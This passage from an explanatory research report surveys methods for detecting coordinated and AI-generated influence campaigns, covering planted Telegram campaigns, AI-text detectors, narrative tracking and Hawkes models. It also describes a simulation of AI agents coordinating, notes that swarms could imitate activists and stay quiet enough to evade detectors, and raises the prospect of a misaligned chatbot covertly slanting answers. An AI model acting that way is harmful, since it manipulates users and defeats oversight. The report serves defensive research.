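An outsider can therefore often show that accounts act together, but it is much harder to show that their identities are false. The platform's registration and device data would help most with this, but they cover only one platform. Minici, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) found that coordination around the 2024 US election frequently extended across X, Facebook and Telegram.

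### Buying fake engagement

Researchers can get around the ground-truth problem by creating the fake activity themselves. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, regularly buys fake engagement and counts how much of it the platforms remove. For the latest test, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts published 126 non-political posts in late 2025. They spent a few hundred euros on likes, comments, shares, views and followers, which came from 30,011 fake accounts.

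| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that the average removal rate for accounts was 50 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024. But on VKontakte, a Russian network, the likes and comments from deleted accounts stayed up. The researchers give two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok.

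Reporting fake accounts to the platforms achieved little. No platform removed more than a quarter of the sample the researchers reported. TikTok cleaned up the posts the researchers showed it but left the same kind of activity on others.

Fake accounts on Instagram and X still cost only about one euro cent each, so the test measures how well platforms resist cheap, mass-produced bots. A campaign with thirty carefully maintained accounts would probably survive longer, but it would have to attract real readers without artificial popularity.

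### What data researchers can get

Much of this research relied on data that has since become harder to obtain. Giglietto and colleagues used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for searching public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Accounts disappeared from CrowdTangle once Facebook removed them, so researchers could not study the networks that Facebook had caught. Meta closed the tool in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved researchers, who do most of their analysis inside a controlled online environment.

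Twitter used to give academics free access to large numbers of posts. The company, now called X, ended this in 2023 and introduced a plan that cost $5,000 a month for one million posts. At that rate, the 19 million posts that Silva and colleagues analysed would have cost $95,000. X has changed its plans since, but searching for unknown campaigns still requires far more data than studying a known one.

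Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study risks such as election manipulation. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that isn't public. This could include records of what a platform showed its users, which would help researchers measure exposure to a campaign.

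The EU has been slow to start enforcing the data-access rules in its Digital Services Act. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. The rules don't cover research into risks outside the EU. Because requests take time to approve, the rules are also more useful for studying past campaigns than for finding current ones.

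### Proposals for permanent monitoring

Most of the studies above looked back at data from a fixed period, but there is a small precedent for continuous monitoring. *A workflow to detect, monitor and update lists* (Giglietto, 2023) describes how researchers followed 435 known coordinated accounts during the 2022 Italian election. They used the accounts' most successful posts to find other accounts spreading the same content, then added those accounts to the list.

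Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to do something similar for all accounts. Detectors would scan live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination, and outsiders would audit the results. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies, would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could use these reports to justify penalties.

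People may worry that whoever runs the detectors would end up policing opinions. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the detectors should judge whether accounts are authentic and independent, not whether their posts are true. This addresses the fear of an official arbiter of truth, but it gives less protection to activists, who coordinate openly and often in sudden bursts. Schroeder and colleagues accept that activists are hard to tell apart from an AI swarm, and they expect operators to train swarms to imitate activists.

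Mistakes would also be common at this scale. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand genuine users on a platform with 100 million of them, it would flag 100,000 innocent people. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account, with a process for handling false positives. But they also warn that people can discredit opponents by falsely calling them bots, and early disclosure would make this easier. Publishing only after a person had reviewed the case would be safer, but it would delay the warning.

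Privacy is another difficulty, because the most useful evidence about identity is also the most personal. The article proposes that the observatory receive only narrowly defined data and that vetted researchers work in protected environments. It also supports stronger proof that accounts belong to real people, but acknowledges that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. As a compromise, it suggests letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously.

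Governments could also abuse such a system. A ruling party might order a platform to treat an opposition movement as a coordinated network, or punish only the platforms its critics use. Schroeder and colleagues recognise this danger and call for audits and transparency. They still favour legal requirements over voluntary ones, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring platforms revenue. They suggest enforcing the rules through commercial pressure, such as removing non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. A government that controlled the criteria could misuse this pressure too, so much depends on whether the auditors are independent of it.

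## Do these detectors work when a language model writes the posts?

Before language models, paid propagandists had little reason to write many versions of the same message. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argues that this made fake grassroots campaigns look much alike in every country it covered. The people running the accounts did not care about the cause, so many put little effort into varying what the accounts did, and their employers usually lacked the resources to make them try harder. With a language model, they can produce many versions with almost no effort.

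*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* used GPT-3.5 to reword posts from two real disinformation campaigns, #StopTheSteal and #Plandemic. The new versions used more varied vocabulary but kept a similar meaning. AI-written campaigns should therefore be harder to detect by comparing words, but comparing meanings might still work.

### Planting a known campaign

Testing this requires accounts known to be run by AI, which are scarce. Telegram, a messaging app that carries a lot of wartime news, doesn't even publish lists of the accounts it removes. One of the few known sets is "fox8", 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT*, researchers found it by searching for posts that revealed, probably by accident, that the accounts were AI-run. Such a search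 would miss accounts with more careful operators.

The alternative is to plant an artificial campaign among real posts. *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches* (Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues) proposed assembling such campaigns from pieces of real ones, because platforms' restrictions on sharing data had left researchers with too little to test on.

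In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted AI-written campaigns in Telegram data. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025. A channel is a feed that its owner broadcasts to subscribers. These channels covered topics including Israel's wars with Hamas and Iran. The study covers only English and Russian text.

Each planted campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each channel the style of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day for it about that day's real headlines. Each channel also had one or four posts a day that promoted the campaign's fictional narrative, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. Using fictional narratives doesn't make the test easier, because the detectors measure coordination, not whether a claim is true. The researchers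 never posted any of these posts to Telegram.

They tried 20 configurations and generated each one three times. In some, every channel copied the same text, while in others each channel reworded it, translated it or restated it in its own style. The configurations also differed in timing, in whether posts included a link, and in whether the campaign ran during a calm fortnight or the first two weeks of the Israel–Iran war.

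### Five detectors

Antonakaki and Ioannidis scored the detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the measure Silva and colleagues used. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it looks for | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same text within an hour | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
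| Shared links | The same link within an hour | 1.00 for posts with a link | 0.48–0.51 for posts without one |
| Synchrony | Posts in the same two-minute intervals | 0.95–0.97 for posts within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 for posts spread over six hours |
| Word overlap | Nearly the same wording within six hours | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.63 for a small campaign with reworded posts |
| Similarity of meaning | Nearly the same meaning within six hours | 1.00 at four narrative posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one narrative post a day |

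The detectors for identical text, shared links and synchronized posting each rely on one behaviour, and they do no better than guessing when a campaign doesn't show it. A detector based on word overlap is harder to evade, because reworded posts often still share rare names. It performed worse when the narrative was a vague rumour with no distinctive names, and when war news filled the channels with similar wording.

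The detector for similarity of meaning uses a model that gives posts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, even if one post is in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign that published four narrative posts per channel per day, and translation didn't help the campaigns evade it at all. In the hardest of these cases, 87 percent of the channels it ranked highest belonged to the campaign.

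That is much better than the 0.75 that the best method in Silva and colleagues' tests averaged on real operations. Part of the gap probably comes from the test. Every planted channel pushed the same message at the same times each day for two weeks, while real operators change topics, take breaks and use accounts with long histories.

### Quiet campaigns

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran two quieter campaigns, with ten channels that each published one narrative post a day. The detector for similarity of meaning scored 0.94 on one and 0.87 on the other. Even at 0.94, a typical campaign channel ranks as less suspicious than about 6 percent of the ordinary channels, or about 12 of the 195. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel on average in the first case, and usually none in the second.

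A rough calculation shows why the difference is so large. The detector measures the share of posts that two channels have in common, then adds up each channel's five strongest matches. In the louder campaigns, four of a channel's 14 daily posts were about the narrative. If all of those matched and nothing else did, the channel would score 5 × 4/14 = 1.4. In the quiet campaigns, only one of 11 daily posts was about the narrative, so the channel would score 5 × 1/11 = 0.45. Among real channels in one calm week, the median score was 0.14, but a tenth scored above 0.44, about as high as a quiet campaign, because they covered the same news in similar ways.

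Lowering the threshold catches more campaign channels but also flags more ordinary ones. To catch eight of the ten channels in the harder quiet campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6 percent of ordinary channels, or about 32, so only a fifth of the flagged channels would belong to the campaign. For the louder campaigns, the same setting flagged at most 0.3 percent of ordinary channels, or fewer than one.

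The mistakes also fell mostly on certain communities. In the harder quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29 percent of channels that collect open-source intelligence, and 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The pattern depends on the detector, since the word-overlap detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. Some of these groups are very small, so the exact rates mean little. But channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat the same state's messages resemble a campaign, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to accuse flagged channels publicly.

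A campaign that posts a quarter as often gives people fewer chances to see its message. A detector that finds only campaigns that post frequently could therefore still be useful, because it could limit how much operators publish. However, the test lasted only two weeks, so it doesn't show whether a year of data would expose a campaign that posts less often.

These results may not carry over to other platforms. The Telegram channels published about 30 messages a day on average, which gives a detector far more to compare than a typical personal account on X or Facebook would. The planted channels were also common, at ten in about 205. On a platform with millions of accounts, false alarms would far outnumber the accounts in a campaign of that size.

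### Recognising AI-written text

Investigators could also look for signs that a machine wrote the posts, but people are bad at this. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) reports on an experiment in which 1,122 people compared real and AI-generated posts about a 2024 US presidential debate. They identified the AI-generated post 58.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They tended to think negative posts were written by humans and positive ones by AI. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, objected that some of the supposedly human posts might also have come from AI. If so, people may be slightly better at spotting AI posts than the result suggests.

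Experience with AI bots doesn't seem to make people more confident that they can spot them. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which 108 teams of Australian students ran AI bots on an imitation social network, producing about seven million posts. The students who answered a survey afterwards were no more confident than before.

Software does better. In *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on material from three social media platforms and found that even the most carefully adjusted output could still be told apart from human writing. But a detector trained on one kind of AI text often fails on another. *When Detection Fails* (2025) criticises earlier research for assuming that the defender knows which model wrote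 the text, or even has access to that model.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tried to make the training data more realistic. They had two open-weight models write replies as 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users, imitating each person's views and style, and trained detectors to tell the real messages from the imitations. The best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on messages from users it had not seen. On the real fox8 accounts, the best of the new detectors scored only 0.72, and existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62.

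Detectors did much better when they judged whole accounts instead of single posts, because one human post can easily look machine-written but twenty posts by the same person rarely all do. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of an account's messages, their best detector reached 0.99 on fox8, and about 0.97 with just 20 messages per account.

This is encouraging, but fox8 is an easy test. Its accounts date from 2023, when models wrote less convincingly, and researchers found them only because their own posts gave them away. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that the larger of their two models was harder to detect, and both are weaker than the best models available now. Very short messages were also harder to detect, which matters on platforms where people mostly write a few words. The drop from 0.97 on Reddit and Telegram to 0.72 on Twitter is a good reason to distrust any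 score until someone has tested the detector on the platform in question.

Even a perfect AI-text detector could not reliably identify covert campaigns. It would flag people who only used a chatbot to translate a post or fix its grammar, and it could miss propaganda that a person copied out by hand.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) therefore combines AI-text detection with a search for coordination. Grimme used a GPT model to write messages, planted them in real streams of posts and trained detectors to recognise them. The method then looks for concentrations of suspected AI messages by user, period and topic. One suspicious post about the audit law would mean little, but 300 in two days from accounts that had never mentioned it would be worth investigating. The method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns.

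Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Nobody knows which of those posts belonged to campaigns, so this result doesn't measure how often the method is right. Some of the growth could come from ordinary supporters who had started using chatbots.

Quiet campaigns will probably be a problem here too. In *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues), an earlier study from the same group, unreliable AI-text detectors could still reveal a campaign, but only if it spread a lot of artificial content at once.

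### Coordination without instructions

All the planted campaigns followed a schedule that the researchers had written. An AI swarm might have no schedule, since each agent could decide for itself what to post. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues studied whether such agents would still behave alike in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025). They put 50 AI agents on a simulated network similar to X. Ten were assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real people.

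The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met regularly to propose strategies, and a separate agent merged their proposals into a shared plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to fellow campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
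| Similarity of meaning between agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Just knowing who their teammates were made the agents coordinate almost as much as having a shared plan did. Their explanations suggest they did this by imitating each other. One agent reposted a message because several teammates had already engaged with it. Investigators looking for a central plan or a private chat might therefore find nothing, even when the accounts are working together.

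However, the agents were easy to tell apart from ordinary users as a group. Even agents that knew only their goal wrote posts that were far more alike and reposted far more of the same content. This suggests that coordination detectors could work against a swarm that isn't following a script. But Orlando and colleagues never asked the agents to avoid detection, and they told all ten to promote the same hashtag, which makes similarity almost inevitable. A simulation with 50 users also can't show how visible ten such agents would be among millions of people on X, or on a platform where reposts and hashtags matter less.

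### When the ordinary users are AI too

When a campaign is planted in old data, nobody in the data can react to it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore also built a simulation of Telegram, the "twin" in the title of their study. In the simulation, Qwen2.5-72B imitated 100 real channels, using their posts from March to May as a guide. Another 20 channels, mostly state media and official accounts, republished their real messages at the original times.

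The simulation was realistic in some ways. When a war began on 13 June, the AI channels received the news only through republished messages, yet their posts about the conflict more than doubled that day. In reality, such posts increased more than tenfold. Over the whole summer, the simulation matched the daily ups and downs better than a simple statistical model did, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.64.

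Every detector failed in the simulation. The detector that measures similarity of meaning had found the reworded campaign perfectly in the real data, but scored only about 0.6 here. One reason was that the simulated campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so the narrative made up a smaller share of their output. The main reason was that the ordinary channels were far too similar to one another, because the same model wrote all their posts about the same headlines. Their median suspicion score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the same channels in the real data, so the whole network looked like one large campaign.

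This failure mainly shows that a simulation full of AI users can be a misleading place to test the detectors. It is little evidence of how well they work on Telegram today. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis take it as a warning that if more people let AI write their posts, real platforms could become more uniform, which would make campaigns harder to pick out.

In some runs of the simulation, the researchers let ordinary channels see the campaign's posts. These channels rarely forwarded the posts, but 10 to 15 per run began publishing the campaign's narrative in their own words. None did so in the runs where the campaign had no audience. AI channels may pick up a rumour much more readily than real editors would, so these numbers are a poor guide to how persuasive a real campaign would be.

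In each run with the reworded campaign, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had adopted the narrative, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. That difference is too small to prove much when the detector was already flagging so many innocent channels. But any detector that relies on similar content faces the same problem, because people persuaded by a campaign start to sound like it. If an AI swarm convinced a group of real veterans that safety audits were a racket, their posts would match the swarm's, and a platform might remove the veterans along with the fake accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that telling persuaded people from fake accounts will take other evidence, such as the history of each account and who influenced whom.

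## What can the way a narrative spreads reveal?

An investigator could follow a claim, such as "safety audits are a racket", instead of comparing accounts. They could ask where the claim first appeared, who picked it up, and whether interest grew gradually or all at once.

### Following a claim as its wording changes

Searching for a fixed phrase stops working once people or language models start to reword it. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, describe a system that groups text by meaning. They ran it on 29 million articles that 4,076 news sites published between January 2022 and July 2023. It works in five steps:

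1. The system cuts each article into passages of at most 100 words, because one article often covers several subjects.
2. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, as the similarity-of-meaning detector did with posts.
3. A clustering algorithm adds each passage to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.
4. Another model judges whether the passage is for, against or neutral towards its subject. Without this step, an article debunking the racket claim could count as spreading it.
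5. A further algorithm uses publication dates to estimate which sites copied stories from which.

The system found 146,212 stories. Hanley and colleagues checked 30 of them and estimated that 99.3 percent of passages were in the right group. Their check doesn't show that each story ended up in only one group. A heavily reworded narrative could be split across several groups, each too small to attract attention.

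According to the copying estimates, reliable sites got 10 percent of their copied stories from unreliable ones, and took about eight days longer than average to pick up those stories. The method also uncovered a network of right-leaning sites, all belonging to Metric Media, that presented themselves as local news.

However, the algorithm uses only dates, and it treats each site that ran a story as influenced by exactly one other site. If two newspapers cover the same press conference a day apart, the second can look as if it copied the first.

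Following a narrative across social media platforms is harder because people write differently on each. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, studied the timing of 2,513 narratives in 2.86 million posts from TikTok, X and Truth Social during the 2024 US presidential election. Of these narratives, 99.2 percent appeared on at least two of the platforms. One, about Ryan Routh's attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, included both TikTok speculation about a conspiracy and X posts about the criminal charge.

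Gerard and colleagues then dated the first appearance of each kind of hostile rhetoric within a narrative. Posts that divided people into "us" and "them" tended to come early, and posts that blamed a group for social problems came last. These dates are weak evidence, though, because a single mislabelled post can change them. A language model assigned the labels, and about 30 percent of its positive labels were wrong on a test set that people had checked.

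A narrative may also have started before the earliest post in a dataset, for example in a private group. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) notes that the early stages of a narrative are hard to observe. Its method looks for a sustained rise in a topic's share of the discussion, which means waiting until the rise has lasted for a while.

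Tracking can still provide an early warning. *Specious Sites* (2023), which describes an earlier version of Hanley and colleagues' system, reports that it could identify misleading narratives for fact-checkers months before they peaked. The test used false narratives that became popular, so it gives little indication of how many others would have been flagged and then faded.

Once analysts know a narrative's route, they can look for where it crosses between communities. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) found that narratives were more likely to move between X and Truth Social through "bridge users", who belong to communities that discuss the same narratives on both platforms. An investigator with limited time could start with those users. A televised debate or a leaked document could also lead accounts on X and TikTok to share the same complex narrative simultaneously, so *Large Language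 Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) goes too far in calling this "a strong signal of inauthentic coordination".

### The shape of a burst

Another approach measures only how attention rises and falls, not what people say. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) gives two examples from internet searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the disaster of December 2004 and then declined slowly. Searches for a Harry Potter film built up before its release and then fell at about the same rate, which suggests that people had been telling each other about it.

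Crane and Sornette tested this distinction on the daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. Their model has two parts. People act at varying delays after something prompts them, with a few waiting a very long time, and each person who watches a video may prompt others to watch it. The model predicts three kinds of burst:

| Cause of the burst | Growth before the peak | Share of all views on the peak day | Decline after *t* days | Views on day 10 compared with day 1 |
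|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger, little sharing | Very little | 80–100% | 1/*t*^1.4 | 4% |
| Outside trigger, a lot of sharing | Very little | 20–80% | 1/*t*^0.6 | 25% |
| Sharing alone | Substantial | 0–20% | 1/*t*^0.2 | 63% |

The three exponents are 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ, where θ describes how long people wait before acting and is about 0.4. About 500,000 videos had bursts. When Crane and Sornette sorted these by the share of views on the peak day, the rates of decline clustered around the three predicted values. Videos with the slowest decline had also grown the most before the peak, as the model predicted. This is good evidence that the three shapes exist, but the tests did not check the videos against records of what triggered their bursts.

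In this model, a batch of fake posts about the audit law is an outside trigger. Attention should collapse within days if nobody else cares, but decline slowly if real people take up the claim. The shape of the decline could therefore help show whether a known campaign had caught on.

The curve of a narrative's spread is much less useful for discovering a campaign. A news report, a celebrity's post or a day of action by open activists is also an outside trigger and can produce the same curve. An operator could also imitate word of mouth by having fake accounts post a little more each day.

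Internal and external causes are entangled most of the time, as *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* acknowledges. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, considers the most important cases to be mixed ones, in which tension builds for a long time and a small push sets off a crisis. If the public already distrusted AI companies and their auditors, a few hundred fake posts might start a large and mostly sincere wave of anger.

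### Counting the posts that other posts cause

A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, puts numbers on this mixture. It is a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Kong, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes*, give the standard formula:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *tᵢ*)

Here λ(*t*) is the expected rate of new posts at time *t*, and μ is the rate at which posts arrive for outside reasons. The sum runs over all earlier posts. A post published at time *tᵢ* adds φ(*t* − *tᵢ*) to the rate, and this contribution fades as the post gets older.

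Suppose each post about the audit law initially adds 0.3 posts per hour, and this effect halves about every 1.4 hours. Added up over time, each post directly prompts 0.6 further posts on average. This number is the branching ratio. If a campaign seeds 100 posts, those prompt 60 more, which prompt 36, then about 22, and so on:

100 + 60 + 36 + 21.6 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 250

The campaign wrote 100 of the 250 posts, and the other 150 are responses to it or to each other. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) derives the general rule that a branching ratio of *n* gives *n* ÷ (1 − *n*) further events for each original one. The total is very sensitive to *n*. The same 100 posts would lead to 200 in all at a ratio of 0.5, and to 500 at 0.8.

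The timing of the 100 posts affects how easy the campaign is to detect, but not the total number of posts. If the operator publishes them all in one morning, most of the 250 posts will appear within a day or so. If the operator publishes one a day, the campaign adds an average of only 2.5 posts a day for 100 days, which nobody would see as a burst on a topic that already attracts hundreds of posts a day.

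Researchers can also fit the model to several groups at once and estimate how much each group prompts the others. *Disinformation Warfare* (2018) did this for links posted by known Russian accounts on Twitter, other Twitter users, Reddit users and members of 4chan's politics board. *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations* (2019) did the same for images the Russian accounts had shared. It estimated that the Russian accounts prompted 2.3 percent of those images' appearances on the social network Gab and 0.2 percent on the 4chan board.

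These studies had fairly good ground truth about which accounts were Russian, but none about who influenced whom. The model treats one post as a likely cause of another if posts like the second tend to appear soon after posts like the first. If a Russian account and a Gab user both responded to the same news story, the model could attribute the slower one's post to the faster one's influence.

Kong and colleagues instead used timing to identify accounts. They trained a neural version of the Hawkes model on when people retweeted each account's posts, without looking at the text. It separated accounts in known Iranian, Russian and Saudi operations from ordinary users with a macro-F1 score of 98.7 percent, a measure that combines precision with the share of accounts found. Rewording a post doesn't hide when people retweet it, so this method could be useful against campaigns that use language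 models. But Twitter's dataset of known operations contained no ordinary users, so the researchers added them, and differences in how the two groups were chosen may have made the task easier. The score also comes only from operations that Twitter had already caught.

*HawkesRank* (2026) proposes using a related model to distinguish "genuine influence from artificially boosted visibility" on social media. The model separates activity with outside causes from activity that a network generates itself. But outside causes include both fake accounts and real news, so someone would still have to find out which was responsible.

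### Scoring sources for signs of coordination

Instead of relying on timing alone, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, combine four measurements of a channel or community:

- Lexical diversity is the average share of distinct words in each stretch of 500 words. A low value may mean that the posts follow a template.
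- Burstiness is (*s* − *m*) ÷ (*s* + *m*), where *m* is the average gap between posts and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps. It is −1 for perfectly regular posting, about 0 for random posting, and close to 1 for extreme bursts. An account that repeatedly posted ten messages a minute apart and then waited a day would score about 0.5.
- Repetition measures how many of a source's 100 most common three-word phrases also appear among those of other sources.
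- Uniformity of meaning is the average similarity between the vectors of up to 800 messages.

They rescale each measurement from 0 to 1, add the last three, subtract lexical diversity and divide by four. A higher score is supposed to indicate more coordination.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis applied the score to 353,223 messages, posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, covering subjects such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They did not know which narratives were synthetic, so they could not calculate precision or a false-positive rate. They relied partly on the rankings being similar across subjects. This is weak evidence, because a channel's language and posting habits also change little between subjects.

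Intel Slava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first on four of the six subjects. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, ranked last on all of them, even though its messages were usually the most uniform in meaning. Rybar ranked low partly because it posts at a steady pace and partly because it writes in Russian. It therefore shares almost no phrases with English-language channels, and the many word forms in Russian make its vocabulary look more diverse. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single measurement is enough. But Rybar's ranking is also a problem for the combined score, because the ranking depended so much on the channel's language.

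Innocent sources can score highly on individual measurements too. Posts in r/CredibleDefense, a Reddit community for military analysis, were very similar in meaning because its members share a specialist vocabulary. The general news community r/news was among the burstiest because many people comment soon after major events.

On US–Ukraine diplomacy, a channel that translates front-line reports scored highest, largely because its posts were concentrated around a few events. The six Telegram channels posted only 369 messages on that subject. A score like this might help an analyst decide what to read first, but it is poor grounds for accusing a channel.

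### How much coordinated accounts contribute

Investigators who know which accounts are coordinated still need to know whether those accounts helped a message spread. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, using cascades, the chains of reposts that start from a single post.

Their method counts the ordinary users who reposted directly from a coordinated account. It then compares that count with the highest one the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in the cascade. If three coordinated accounts passed a post to two ordinary users and could have reached six, their influence was a third of the maximum.

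The first dataset came from Twitter during the 2019 UK general election. Twitter's data linked every retweet to the original author, so the researchers reconstructed the retweet chains by assuming that people retweeted from the most recent retweeter they followed. In the larger cascades, coordinated accounts often achieved only about 10 percent of their possible influence. This agrees with *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), which found that coordinated accounts had a negligible impact on other users.

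A coordination detector had flagged the UK accounts, and nobody had verified that they were fake. Di Marco and colleagues say the low figure could mean that the campaign was ineffective or that the detector had flagged the wrong accounts.

The second dataset had better ground truth because it consisted of state-backed operations that the platform had identified. In simulations on the retweet networks, a message had a 30 percent chance of passing along each connection. Accounts in most of the Iranian operations spread messages further than the same number of accounts at the core of the network, while accounts in Russian and Chinese operations generally spread them less far.

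Because these messages were simulated, the results show only how well placed the accounts were and do not measure what the accounts achieved. The method also works only after a message has spread, and it cannot show whether anyone who reposted the message changed their mind.

### Campaigns with sincere participants

Both the Hawkes estimates and the cascade method need a list of the campaign's accounts. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) shows how hard it can be to compile that list when real activists do much of the campaign's work.

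In November 2017, Starbird and colleagues published a study of Twitter arguments about the Black Lives Matter movement. Soon afterwards, a committee of the US House of Representatives released a list of accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. The researchers recognised several from their data, including some they had featured in the paper. The agency's accounts had been active on both sides of the argument.

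The agency first tweeted about the movement roughly 18 months after it began. The operation had joined a genuine movement and tried to steer it, so a perfect narrative tracker would have correctly traced the movement to sincere activists. About 300 accounts that posed as Black activists or white conservatives received 85 percent of all retweets of the agency's English-language posts.

The agency also attached itself to people who were already coordinating openly. The Patriotic Journalist Network was a group of American conservatives who used shared tools, some automated, to make their messages go viral. The Russian accounts used its hashtag and retweeted one of its influential members more than 1,140 times. A burst of posts from this group could therefore include both open activism and a covert operation.

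In the campaign against the White Helmets, the Syrian rescue group, sincere participants were even more important. Critical accounts outnumbered supportive ones by about 40 percent and posted about three times as much. Most of the core accounts seemed to belong to genuine activists, but a few prominent ones appeared to belong to agents of foreign governments or other groups. Russian state media gave some critics a larger audience by interviewing them. Starbird and colleagues found it very hard to tell the activists from the impostors.

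An AI swarm could work the same way. Its accounts could join existing groups that distrust safety audits, praise members who make the most useful arguments, and introduce them to each other. Most of the posts would then come from real people who meant what they said, and deleting the swarm's accounts would leave the narrative in place.

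## What if the persuasion happens in private conversations with a chatbot?

Coordination detectors and narrative trackers rely on public posts. Someone who controlled a popular chatbot could persuade people without posting anything. The chatbot could be slightly negative about safety audits whenever a user asked about AI regulation, and each user would see only their own conversation. Investigators would have no fake accounts to compare and no recurring text to search for, since a chatbot words its answers differently each time.

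The simplest way to make a chatbot push a view covertly is to edit its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives it before every conversation. Managers or a single employee acting alone could do this. A misaligned chatbot could slant its answers without anyone's help. Training may also accidentally bias a chatbot. That would not be a covert campaign, but it could change opinions in the same way and would look the same to an outsider.

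### Experiments with slanted assistants

In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people in the United States were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side or the other. Afterwards, 45 percent of the people with the positive assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted people's views by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

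Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, followed it with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that suggestions favouring standardised testing moved people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect. About 30 percent of people accepted none of the suggestions, but they still shifted towards the assistant's view. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. People who write with an opinionated assistant spend less time coming up with their own ideas and more time reacting to the assistant's.

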